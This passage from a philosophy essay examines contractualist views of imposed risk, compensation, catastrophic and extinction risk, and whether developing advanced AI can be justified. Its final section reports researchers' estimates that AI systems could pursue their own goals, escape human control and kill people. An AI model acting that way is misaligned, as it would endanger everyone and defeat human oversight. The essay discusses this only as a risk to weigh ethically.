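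The reply from risk aversion is stronger. The objection depends on a dollar being worth the same to Jeb before and after the accident. But a dollar is usually worth more to someone who has just lost his livelihood, which is why people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Suppose each person under the flight paths values the promise of full compensation as much as 18 dollars in hand. The 15-dollar payment is then too small. Endörfer replies that a larger payment would be enough, and that the extra cost would hardly burden anyone if enough people shared it.

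Suppose the travellers offer $20. They could instead promise full compensation and add $2 in cash. The people at risk would value this package just as highly, and each traveller could expect to pay $1.40 instead of $2. Every traveller therefore has a complaint of 60 cents against the cash alone. Since nobody has a complaint against the package, it doesn't matter that the travellers' complaints are small or that contractualists can't add them up. The travellers can match any cash offer more cheaply with a package that pays people after they are hurt.

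This also answers Endörfer's point about schemes that pay both before and after an injury. Someone who is indifferent to risk would accept one dollar now in place of 50 cents now and 500,000 dollars after an injury, but a cautious person would not. Endörfer adds that there might be more injuries than expected, which would make the promised payments cost more than paying cash up front. That is possible, but on the ex ante view the travellers' burden is measured by its expected size.

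The reply from risk aversion works only if the promise is worth more to people than it costs, including the cost of checking claims. This is plausible for medical bills and lost earnings but less so for pain, since people seldom buy insurance against suffering that money won't relieve. Ex ante contractualists can therefore justify paying for Jeb's care and replacing his income, but perhaps not compensating him for everything he lost. Their reason for compensating him would be that the promise was a good bargain for him beforehand, whereas Endörfer thinks compensation is mainly meant to lighten the burden of the person who is hurt.

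### Who should pay

Cai observes that many common risks are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen. Theories of social insurance tend to treat these risks as given and ask whether the state should help people deal with them. Cai thinks the society must first justify imposing them. One reason, given in Cai's later thesis, *Risk and justice* (2023), is that subjecting people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy. Under the resulting compensation principle, a society may impose a risk only if it guarantees the eventual victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable level, and everyone who benefits from the risk must share the cost. Cai sees social insurance as a way to do this.

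Under this principle Jeb pays nothing towards compensation for air accidents, because he gains nothing from flying. Bob, the pedestrian who gained a great deal from cars, pays into the scheme for road accidents, and his family can draw on it. The careful airline and its passengers have to pay even though they have done nothing wrong. However, the principle does not entirely separate whether a risk is permissible from what is owed to those it harms, since it permits the flights only if compensation is guaranteed. If nobody sets up the scheme, the flights are wrong. Endörfer agrees that we need something like Cai's principle, but denies that the ex ante view can support it in cases like Jeb's.

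Song (2019), in *Regarding a Risk‐Pooling System of compensation*, proposes that anyone who imposes a risk pay its expected cost into a common pool, from which anyone who is hurt draws roughly the actual cost of the injury. A driver whose trip creates a one-in-a-million risk of a 12-million-dollar injury pays 12 dollars, whether or not she hits anybody. This should suit ex ante contractualists who deny moral luck, because two equally careful drivers pay the same. It also answers the callousness objection, because the victim receives 12 million dollars. The pool would need a reserve, since even if ten injuries are expected, there is about a 5 per cent chance of more than fifteen.

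Song defends the pool by its results, including lower information costs and better deterrence. Contractualists can't use that defence if it depends on adding up small advantages to many people, but they can defend the pool by comparing the 20 dollars with the cheaper package. They would still have to choose whether to charge the people who impose a risk or those who benefit from it. For flying, the choice makes little difference, because airlines would pass the charge on in fares. It matters more for a factory whose fumes drift over a town but whose customers live abroad and would not notice a small rise in price. If competition prevents the owners from raising prices, only a direct levy on the customers would share the cost as Cai's principle requires.

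In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm describes a further use for compensation, even when everyone has agreed to an activity. People who live beside a nuclear power station bear more of its risk than people who live far away. We can compensate them for their larger share, and sincerely regret it, without regretting the power station. For the regret to be sincere, she suggests, we may have to ensure that later policies don't expose the same people again.

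None of this assumes that anyone acted wrongly. Suppose instead that the airline skipped its inspections, so the risk was not justified. All ten million people under the flight paths faced this risk, and on the ex ante view they all seem to have the same complaint. James suggests that ex ante contractualists can still say that the person wronged is the person injured. Jeb's objection would be that the airline acted when it was in a position to know that someone in his situation was likely to get hurt.

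This explains why Jeb, and not his neighbours, can demand redress from the airline. But the airline treated them all the same way before the debris fell, so a view that judges conduct by what the agent could know has trouble explaining why it wronged only Jeb. Hayenhjelm instead counts two wrongs, exposing people to an excessive risk and causing actual harm to a few of them. An ex ante contractualist could say that the airline wronged everyone under the flight paths, and that Jeb has a larger claim because only he was injured.

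### What the ex post view needs

Ex post contractualists can explain why a token payment is not enough, because they compare burdens as they will be once somebody has been hurt. Suppose a ban on flying would cost a keen traveller 20,000 dollars over a lifetime. A victim with an uncompensated loss of 12 million dollars has a far stronger complaint, so flying without compensation is wrong. If each victim receives at least 11.98 million dollars, their remaining loss is no greater than the traveller's, and flying becomes permissible. The ex post view is therefore less prohibitive than its critics suppose, as Endörfer points out, but it requires nearly full compensation, paid to the people who need it.

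First, the view has to assume that the injury is foreseeable. Endörfer does not apply it to harms that will probably never happen, and allows that ex post contractualists may discount these. He sets the threshold at roughly a 1/n risk for each of n people, which he equates with a probability near one that somebody will be hurt. The two are not the same, as the case of the randomly firing guns showed, but the difference doesn't matter in Jeb's case, because ten million people share the risk and somebody is almost certain to be hurt.

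But if Jeb were the only person living under a flight path, the callousness would return. Rüger's formula multiplies the strongest complaint in each outcome by the probability of that outcome. The complaint against giving Jeb 15 dollars in advance would be a one-in-a-million chance of losing about 12 million, or 12 dollars. The complaint against withholding the 15 dollars and promising compensation instead would be almost exactly 15 dollars. The formula would therefore favour paying in advance, and Jeb would have no further claim under it if debris then hit him. With two people under the flight path, the first complaint would rise to 24 dollars and the formula would favour the promise, so Jeb's claim to 12 million dollars would depend on whether he had a neighbour.

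The view also assumes that others can afford to pay compensation. Those who would have to pay can object too, and if the bill is too large for each of them, Endörfer thinks the ex post view will tend to prohibit the activity. Money also cannot make every risk acceptable. Nobody may point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and then pay for the injury. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can condemn this because of the kind of conduct it is, however much compensation the victim receives.

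Hayenhjelm doubts that a promise of compensation can justify imposing a risk. She is responding to the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, whose solution, as she describes it, permits people to impose risks if they commit in advance to paying for any harm. In her view, compensation can right a wrong only if it expresses regret and an intention not to do the same again, and someone who plans to keep imposing the risk can't offer that. This is a good objection to treating payment as the repair of a violated right. It is weaker against the ex post view, on which the promise reduces the victim's burden, so there may be no wrong to repair.

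The hardest assumption to defend is that money can make good the harm. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair distribution of risk when the harm is reversible, but necessarily fails when the harm is irreversible, as death most clearly is, so society must regulate such risks fairly in advance. Endörfer would still let ambulances speed if this saves more lives than it takes, since numbers can break ties between equal complaints. This defence does not cover holiday flights, and he accepts that we should perhaps not route aircraft over people's homes, or set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths. Money would support Bob's family, but the strongest complaint is Bob's own, and he cannot be compensated. Compensation therefore does not make the ex post view less prohibitive for deaths like his.

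## What do these theories say about risks that could kill everyone?

Compensation cannot help people who die, and if everyone dies, no one is left to pay it. We therefore have to decide beforehand whether we may run such a risk. Consider two policies for the eight billion people now alive. Under policy A, each person has an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Under policy B, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 under both policies.

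### Independent and shared risks

The ex ante test ranks the two policies equally. Each person's prospect is the same under both, so nobody has a complaint against choosing either one over the other. If a life is worth 10 points, each policy makes a person's prospect 0.00001 points worse than it would be with no risk.

Ex post contractualists choose B. Under A, between 7,700 and 8,300 people will almost certainly die, so someone is sure to have a complaint of nearly 10. Policy B is Steuwer's gas case on a global scale, so the strongest complaint against it is only 0.00001.

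On a theory that also counts the people who would have lived later, A is better. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, cites Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity can recover from the first war but not the second. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill very conservatively estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 million lives. A few thousand scattered deaths would hardly affect how many people live later.

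| | Policy A (independent risks) | Policy B (shared risk) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest ex ante complaint | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Neither |
| Strongest ex post complaint | Almost 10 | 0.00001 | B |
| Expected loss of present lives | 8,000 | 8,000 | Neither |
| Expected loss including future lives | About 8,000 | More than 100 million | A |

The complaints in the table are against each policy compared with a third option that carries no risk.

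Economists call the preference for A "catastrophe aversion". Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. A catastrophe-averse planner might, for example, minimise the expected square of the number of deaths. The expected square is about 64 million for A and 64 trillion for B, so this planner considers B a million times worse. The ex post contractualist, by contrast, finds the strongest complaint against A a million times stronger than the strongest complaint against B.

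*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich 2017) proves for two people that, if each person's own risk stays the same, the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic as the two risks become more closely correlated. Suppose that two people each have a 10 per cent chance of death. If the risks are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both die and a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. If they live or die together, both chances are 10 per cent. This helps to explain why these views conflict, since catastrophe-averse planners worry about the higher chance of losing both people, while ex post contractualists welcome the lower chance of losing anyone.

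Whether people should share a risk sometimes depends on how their deaths would affect others. The American president and vice-president fly separately so that the country does not lose both. Rheinberger and Treich contrast them with Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but Schelling thought they should fly together because that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

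Effects like these can break the ex ante tie. A person with ten close friends and relatives has about a ten-in-a-million risk of bereavement under A and almost none under B, which gives her a reason to prefer B. If she cares a great deal about whether her children or her life's work will outlast her, she has a reason to prefer A. The test ranks A and B equally only if we assume that death is equally bad for a person no matter who else dies.

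Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people leaning towards the more catastrophic option, 3 show the opposite and 3 are mixed. People's answers also depend heavily on wording. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a choice about a disease in terms of deaths, 78 per cent of people preferred a gamble on which all 600 victims might die to the certain death of 400. When they described the same choice in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain outcome. Most of the surveys concerned fewer than a thousand lives, so they are a poor guide to what people think about extinction.

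The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a government should give a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths. He thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. A contractualist can use this argument only if the extra harm falls on particular people, such as survivors living in a ruined country, but extinction would leave no survivors to bear it.

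The ex ante test can also miss a disaster that is certain. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a form of climate change that is sure to do great harm, though nobody can tell whom it will hurt and whom it will benefit. If each person's chance of gaining makes up for her chance of losing, the change counts as harmless under a theory based only on expected well-being, and nobody would have a complaint under the ex ante test.

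### A small cut in a large risk

Most practical decisions about catastrophes concern what we should give up to make them less likely. Suppose that a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save 8,000 living people in expectation, but each of them has an ex ante claim of only 0.000001. One person who will certainly die without our help has a claim a million times as strong, so under the test we should save that person and abandon the project.

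Curran argues that ex post contractualists must agree. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI safety. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all of them. The research would halve that risk, saving fifty lives in expectation.

If the risks were independent, about a hundred people would die without the research and about fifty with it, so an ex post contractualist could point to about fifty people the research would save. But the risks are shared, so either everyone survives or 100 million people die. Arthur must therefore discount each of the 100 million complaints of death to five in ten million of its full strength, or 0.000005 points, while each patient has a complaint of almost 10. The ex ante and ex post views both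 favour the patients.

Curran thinks that partial aggregation doesn't change this, because we exclude claims this weak before adding any up. Under a test she draws from Alex Voorhoeve, a claim counts beside a stronger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to bear their own loss to save the other person from theirs. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road, and nobody else can help. He must cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that tiny risks of death are as irrelevant beside a near-certain death as headaches are.

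The example shows what one person must risk for another, but what it implies for large groups is less clear. If each of 100 million people had to accept an independent five-in-ten-million risk of dying to save ten patients, about fifty of them would die, whereas none would die if each accepted a headache instead.

Francis's version of partial aggregation discounts small risks when adding claims up but not when deciding whether they are serious enough to count. It favours the research, because the claims on that side total 500 points and the patients' claims total 100. Curran rejects a simpler proposal, on which we decide which claims are relevant before discounting any of them. That proposal would forbid a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant, since the travellers' convenience could never count beside a death, however improbable. Francis avoids this objection because on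 his view the islander's tiny risk is too weak to exclude the travellers' claims.

Curran's deeper objection is that if Arthur funds the research, he cannot tell the ten patients that he expects to save anyone, because he is almost certain his money will make no difference. Francis would answer that each of the 100 million gains the same reduction in risk whether or not other people's fates are linked to hers. Curran and Francis disagree about whether a justification should appeal to what will probably happen or to what each person stands to gain.

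### Volcanoes and budgets

The same reasoning seems to rule out much ordinary protection against disasters. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all of them. We can either remove the danger or save Donald, a patient in a distant city. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but on both views each resident's claim has a strength of 0.005 and Donald's has a strength of almost 10, so we should save Donald. Curran acknowledges that this is hard for contractualists to accept, since governments seem obliged to deal with such dangers.

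Her first reply, available only to ex post contractualists, is to judge whole programmes of protection. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that protects enough places can expect to save someone. If every volcano were like this one, the government would have to make about 6,000 cities safe to have a 95 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. Many real hazards are more likely, so a smaller programme would be enough. If each project instead cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million, and the projects worked independently, the government would need about three million of them for the same chance. Curran thinks this makes the reply impractical for the catastrophes that concern longtermists, who hold that we should often give priority to improving the far future.

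She admits two weaknesses in this reply. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems worthwhile, but a complaint discounted by 30 per cent is still weaker than Donald's, so contractualists would need partial aggregation to justify it. Someone could also add a useless project to a justified programme and claim the same justification for it.

Her second reply is that some measures are known to work when disaster comes. Earthquake-resistant buildings will save lives whenever the next earthquake strikes, so their chance of saving someone grows as we look further ahead. Looking further ahead doesn't help with the far future, because the problem there is that we can't reliably influence it. But for rare disasters, this defence depends on looking very far ahead. If the volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting each year, protecting the city has an even chance of saving anyone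 only after about 1,400 years, and nearly all the people it might save are not yet born.

Ex ante contractualists give a different answer if the government sets its budget early enough. Suppose Arthur's ten patients belong to the same country of 100 million, and nobody has fallen ill yet. Each citizen has a one-in-ten-million chance of becoming one of the ten, and the research would reduce her risk of death by five in ten million. Funding the research improves everyone's prospects, so the test requires it. But once the ten fall ill, each of them has a claim of nearly 10, and the test requires the government to take the money back. A government that followed the test at every stage could therefore never carry out the plan that was best for all its citizens.

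Moreno makes a related point on behalf of people who think that numbers never matter in themselves. People who do not know which group they will be in can agree to a rule of saving the larger group, because each is more likely to belong to it. Moreno denies that this argument extends to future generations, because people alive now know that a rule counting everyone who will ever live would put them last, and people not yet born cannot agree to anything.

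### Malaria nets

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on how to do good, uses the ex ante view to compare giving money for nets that protect people from malaria with giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction.

1. We should prevent a few people from suffering grave harms rather than prevent many people from suffering much smaller ones, as in Transmitter Room.
2. On the ex ante view, the same holds for large and small chances of one harm. Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. We should protect Amy, although protecting the others would save two lives in expectation and protecting her saves only half a life.
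3. Nets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

The third step depends on the numbers. In the places where the Against Malaria Foundation distributes nets, malaria kills fewer than three people in a thousand each year. A net lasts about two years, so it reduces an average recipient's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a claim of 0.06. Rethink Priorities cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the largest man-made extinction risk other than AI is one in thirty. If a project removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, each living person's risk falls by one in 300,000. That gives each person a claim of about 0.00003, roughly 1,800 times weaker than the net recipient's.

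Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would take priority if the danger to people now alive were large enough and a donor could reduce it enough, although it doubts that most people should believe both. It also allows that a small chance of fifty years' torture could give someone a stronger claim than a larger chance of death. To keep such unlikely harms from dominating decisions, it suggests that contractualists may ignore very low probabilities. The formula for prospects has no such cut-off, so a bad enough outcome always makes up for its low probability.

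Critics who replied online doubted that contractualism favours nets. One imagined a woman, Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless Americans contribute about three dollars each, a billion dollars in total, to cure her. Mary's claim has a strength of 10, while an average recipient's claim to a net has a strength of no more than 0.06. The test would therefore favour spending the billion dollars on Mary, although the same money could buy more than 300 million nets at about three dollars each, which might save tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

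Another critic imagined two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will kill a man alone in a large field. The second will kill a thousand people somewhere in the world's large cities, but nobody can tell which thousand. If four billion people live in those cities, each has a claim of 0.0000025 and the man has a claim of 10, so under the test we should save the man. The result is the same even if the second missile would kill a billion of them, because each person's claim would then be 2.5.

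The missile case is a serious problem for the ex ante test, but not for ex post contractualists. They are certain that the second missile will kill people, so they can let numbers break the tie between equal complaints and save the thousand. This doesn't answer Curran, because in her case of shared risk probably nobody will die. Anyone who thinks we should protect both the cities and humanity has to reject both views or supplement them.

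The philosopher Bob Fischer, who wrote the Rethink Priorities argument with an anonymous colleague, called the problem of statistical lives bad but not decisive. He treated ex ante contractualism as one of several seriously flawed theories worth consulting. He aimed to show that anyone who gives such views some weight should probably not spend everything on preventing extinction. He also agreed with a suggestion that partial aggregation could let the combined claims of many people who receive bed nets outweigh Mary's.

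That suggestion needs a threshold low enough for a 0.6 per cent chance of death to count alongside certain death, but high enough to exclude a chance of one in 300,000. Curran's test might supply one, if you may refuse to run a 0.6 per cent risk to save a stranger but must accept a risk of one in 300,000. On Francis's view both risks count, so work to prevent extinction could again take priority, since cutting eight billion people's risk by one in 300,000 would save about 27,000 lives in expectation.

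One of the critics noted that the result also depends on how much money we consider at once. Suppose that 2,000 donors could each cut the risk of extinction by one in 300,000. Together they would reduce every living person's risk by about 0.67 percentage points, which is a claim of 0.067. If they all bought nets instead, they would protect many more children, but the average recipient's claim would still be no higher than 0.06, because each net goes to somebody new, while each cut in the risk of extinction benefits the same people. As with reopening after a lockdown, the test gives opposite answers, favouring nets if we consider one gift at a time and work to prevent extinction if we consider the gifts together. Since contractualists assess principles for everyone in the donors' position, they have some reason to consider the gifts together.

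### People who do not exist yet

The discussion so far has considered only the complaints of people now alive. The ex ante formula is difficult to extend to future people because it compares each person's prospects under different options. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so extinction does not worsen the prospects of any of them.

The formula also has a problem when future people will certainly exist but our choice affects who they are. In a case by Parfit, a community can bury nuclear waste in a way that is safe for at least three centuries and slightly raises living standards during the first. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about forty. By then the policy has changed who met whom and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed without it. Their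 lives are short but worth living, so the policy seems to have made none of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Rethink Priorities treats each merely possible person as having a claim, then discounts that claim by how unlikely the person is to exist. Even if we know who the parents will be, the chance that they will have that particular child is minute. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, which could combine in about 700 quadrillion ways. Each possible person's claim is therefore close to zero, however bad the danger we create.

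Rahul Kumar, who also defended the ex ante view of compensation, thinks this is the wrong place to look for the complaint. Contractualists assess principles from standpoints, such as that of a person who lives near the waste after the earthquake. Anyone in that position has a reason not to want her life cut short, and we don't need to know who she will be. Kumar argues that we already think about risk this way, because we judge a motorist's chance of a crash by looking at people in similar circumstances, not at her unique identity. Suppose a doctor tells a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to prevent a serious birth defect. If they ignore the advice and have a healthy child, they still put that child at risk, although they could not have known which child it would be.

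Kumar's approach gives future people much stronger claims than Rethink Priorities allows. Somebody will almost certainly live near the site in the distant future unless humanity dies out first, so we should discount the harm by the chance of an earthquake and hardly at all by the chance that nobody will be there. The community gains only a slightly higher standard of living. If the earthquake is likely enough, a person in the position of a future resident can reasonably reject the policy.

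A critic can reply that the victims would waive their complaint because they are glad to be alive. Kumar accepts that they may be unable to regret the decision wholeheartedly, but he denies that this makes the decision permissible. The community made its choice without thought for particular people, and the victims can blame it for showing too little concern for whoever would come later.

This explains why we shouldn't leave hazards for later generations, but it doesn't give anybody a complaint about extinction. The standpoint of the person who lives near the waste matters because somebody will occupy it and suffer. If humanity dies out, nobody will occupy the later standpoints or bear a burden in them. So contractualists who follow Kumar can object to policies that make future lives worse, and those who die in the catastrophe can object to dying, but the loss of all later generations adds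 nothing to the case against B.

Some contractualists may prefer to count complaints only from people known to exist, and Zameska's argument for favouring a definite person over a possible one lends some support to this. The restriction would have unwelcome consequences even for risks that fall far short of extinction. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, where it later cuts a child. Under this restriction, the child would have no complaint if she was not yet born when the glass was left. Parfit's waste policy would also be permissible however likely the earthquake was, because none of the victims was alive when the community chose it.

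Contractualists could still say that we have duties concerning future generations that we owe to no one. Kumar thinks this concedes too much, because we normally give what we owe to particular people priority over other moral reasons. If our duties concerning the future were owed to no one, a worker who would lose her job because of climate policy could claim priority over everyone who will suffer from a hotter climate in two hundred years.

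Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same complaints as we do and that the size of the future population is fixed. She still finds their claims on us weak, because we can rarely change anyone's prospects in the far future by more than a tiny amount. She allows some exceptions. Money left in trust might reliably benefit later people, and giving priority to the worst off could strengthen the claims of future people who will be very badly off. If she is right, solving the non-identity problem would let contractualists condemn the buried waste, where one decision causes much of the harm, but would seldom oblige anyone to neglect a dying patient for the sake of the distant future.

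Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to each other, so a contractualist can believe that human extinction would be a terrible loss without believing that it would wrong the people who never come to exist. But she must decide whether this loss can outweigh a complaint from someone alive now. Greaves and MacAskill think that high enough stakes override ordinary moral constraints. If she agrees, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 trillion future people may outweigh the claims of Arthur's ten patients, because so many more people are affected. If she disagrees, she must save the ten patients however many future people would otherwise have lived. Curran suspects that no moral theory can consistently permit work on preventing catastrophes while refusing to let many small harms outweigh a death.

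## Can developing advanced AI be justified to each person it endangers?

Arthur's patients had the stronger claim because his donation would have changed each person's risk by only a tiny amount. A company that builds a dangerous AI system, by contrast, helps create the risk, and many people who work on such systems think the risk is large.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two routes to catastrophe. People could use powerful AI as a weapon, for example to make biological agents, or they could lose control of it. Some researchers who estimate the chance of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, talks about an "AI takeover", in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them.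 According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or soon afterwards.

In an interview he gave in November 2026, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Scribner also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent but called all such estimates wild guesses. Another pioneer, Yann LeCun, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nobody can calculate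 these probabilities as an actuary would, but a 5 per cent risk of death for everyone is well within the range that informed people take seriously.

### A strong complaint for everyone

If a life is worth 10 points, a 5 per cent risk of death gives each living person a complaint of 0.5 points. This is 50,000 times as strong as a complaint about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and as strong as a hostage's complaint about permanent disfigurement in the glass boxes case. Each person's complaint is serious even without adding up all eight billion or considering future generations.

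In the case of the polluting plant with a hundred owners, the ex ante test favored the owners because each member of the public had an expected loss of only 12 dollars. At the same value per life, a 5 per cent risk of death is an expected loss of 600,000 dollars. A customer who had to do without a useful assistant would lose much less than that. A company's founder might have to forgo billions, but she would still be rich, so her life would go only slightly worse.

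Ex post contractualists reach the same figure because everyone would die together, so the dispute about unidentified victims hardly matters here. Each person faces the risk personally. Christiano described it this way when he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

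Developers may still be able to justify the risk if somebody has even more to lose from their holding back.

### The child and the patient

Suppose that developing an AI system carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone immediately and a 20 per cent chance of curing a patient who has one year to live, which would give her 30 more years. A child has 60 years ahead of him and would gain nothing from the system. We can measure the patient's and the child's complaints in expected years of life.

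- The child loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 years if we develop the system.
- The patient gains 0.20 × 30 − 0.05 × 1 = 5.95 years if we develop it.

The patient's complaint against holding back is almost twice as strong as the child's complaint against going ahead, so the ex ante test favours development. Rüger's ex post formula gives the same result, because it compares a 20 per cent chance of losing 30 years with a 5 per cent chance of losing 60.

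Most people would be worse off if development went ahead. If the eight billion people now alive have 40 years left on average, they would lose 16 billion expected years in total to the risk, while ten million patients like this one would gain only about 60 million. A utilitarian who counted years of life would hold back, whereas the ex ante test would favour development for the sake of a single patient. Refusing to add up complaints protects each person from being endangered for a company's profit, but it also allows everyone to be endangered if one person has a strong enough claim to the benefits.

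The verdict depends on these estimates. If the chance of a cure stays at 20 per cent, the child has the stronger complaint once the risk of extinction exceeds about 9.8 per cent, which is below Hubinger's estimate. If the risk stays at 5 per cent, the chance of a cure must be above about 10 per cent for the verdict to hold. That is a lot to expect within a year, since new treatments must go through clinical trials before most patients can get them.

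Contractualists can also object that the developer would endanger the child but would only fail to help the patient, whose illness it did not cause. If endangering people counts for about twice as much as failing to help them, the two complaints are equal, and if it counts for more, the developer must hold back. Many people would give it much more weight, since they think it wrong to kill one person to save two. But the weight needed depends on the risk. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent, endangering people would have to count for almost ten times as much as failing to help them.

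A third option is to develop the system more slowly, with six months of safety work. Suppose this would cut the risk to 2 per cent and the chance of a cure in time for the patient to 18 per cent. A fourth option is ten years of safety work, which would cut the risk to 1 per cent, but the patient would be dead by then. The table shows all four options without any extra weight for endangering people.

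| | Patient's expected gain (years) | Child's expected loss (years) | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop | 0 | 0 | 5.95 (patient) |
| Develop now | 5.95 | 3 | 3 (child) |
| Develop after six months | 5.39 | 1.19 | 1.19 (child) |
| Develop after ten years | 0 | 0.5 | 5.95 (patient) |

The test now favours the six-month delay, and still does if endangering people counts four times as much as failing to help them. So even someone who accepts the patient's claim has no argument for building the system as fast as possible. The ten-year delay does badly because it doesn't help the patient. If no short delay were possible, the test would favour developing the system now, unless endangering people counted for more than failing to help them.

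Christiano thinks the speed of development makes a large difference to the risk. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* that he said building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of a takeover. Developers could also look for the cure with specialised medical systems that pose much less danger. The patient's claim to treatment supports building a more dangerous system only if nothing safer would treat her equally well.

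### If everybody would live much longer

The child in the invented case gains nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nearly everyone now alive would gain enormously from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, everyone's annual risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever

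(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds if x is below about 97 per cent. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom looks for the policy that gives people now alive the most expected life, sometimes adjusted for quality or with extra weight for the worse off. This is not a contractualist argument, but an ex ante contractualist who accepted his assumptions would have to agree that launching is better than never launching. With a 5 per cent risk, the child's life expectancy would rise from 60 years to 1,330, and nobody would have a complaint.

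People would still disagree about when to launch. Bostrom's simplest model of timing gives the best delay in years as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m is the present yearly death rate and n is the death rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left should then want to wait about eight months, someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years, and someone with one year left should want an immediate launch. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay.

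The ex ante test shortens the wait much more. The person with one year left would lose about 1,100 expected years if we waited four years, whereas the person with 60 years left would lose about 22 if we launched immediately instead of waiting four years. The strongest complaint is smallest if we launch after about a week. On Bostrom's assumptions, following the test would mean that everyone gives up nearly all the benefit of further safety work for the sake of whoever is closest to death.

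A contractualist who finds this absurd can question how it measures complaints. In these figures, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom allows that later years may be worth less, and finds that this makes the best delays somewhat longer. He also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That view reverses the verdict in the invented case. If the patient is 55, only 14 of her extra years come before she turns 70, so she gains about 2.75 years in expectation, less than the child's loss of 3. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks we value old age less only due to the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

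Bostrom's calculation also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. He says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of people killed. An online critic replied that few people would accept a launch that killed 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's prospects would be slightly better with the launch, so the ex ante test would permit it. Ex post contractualists could refuse, but only if they held that being killed is a greater loss than missing out on more than a thousand extra years of life.

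Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work is likely to achieve most. He does not draw this policy directly from his models. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's paper mostly favours rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

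### Who has agreed to the risk?

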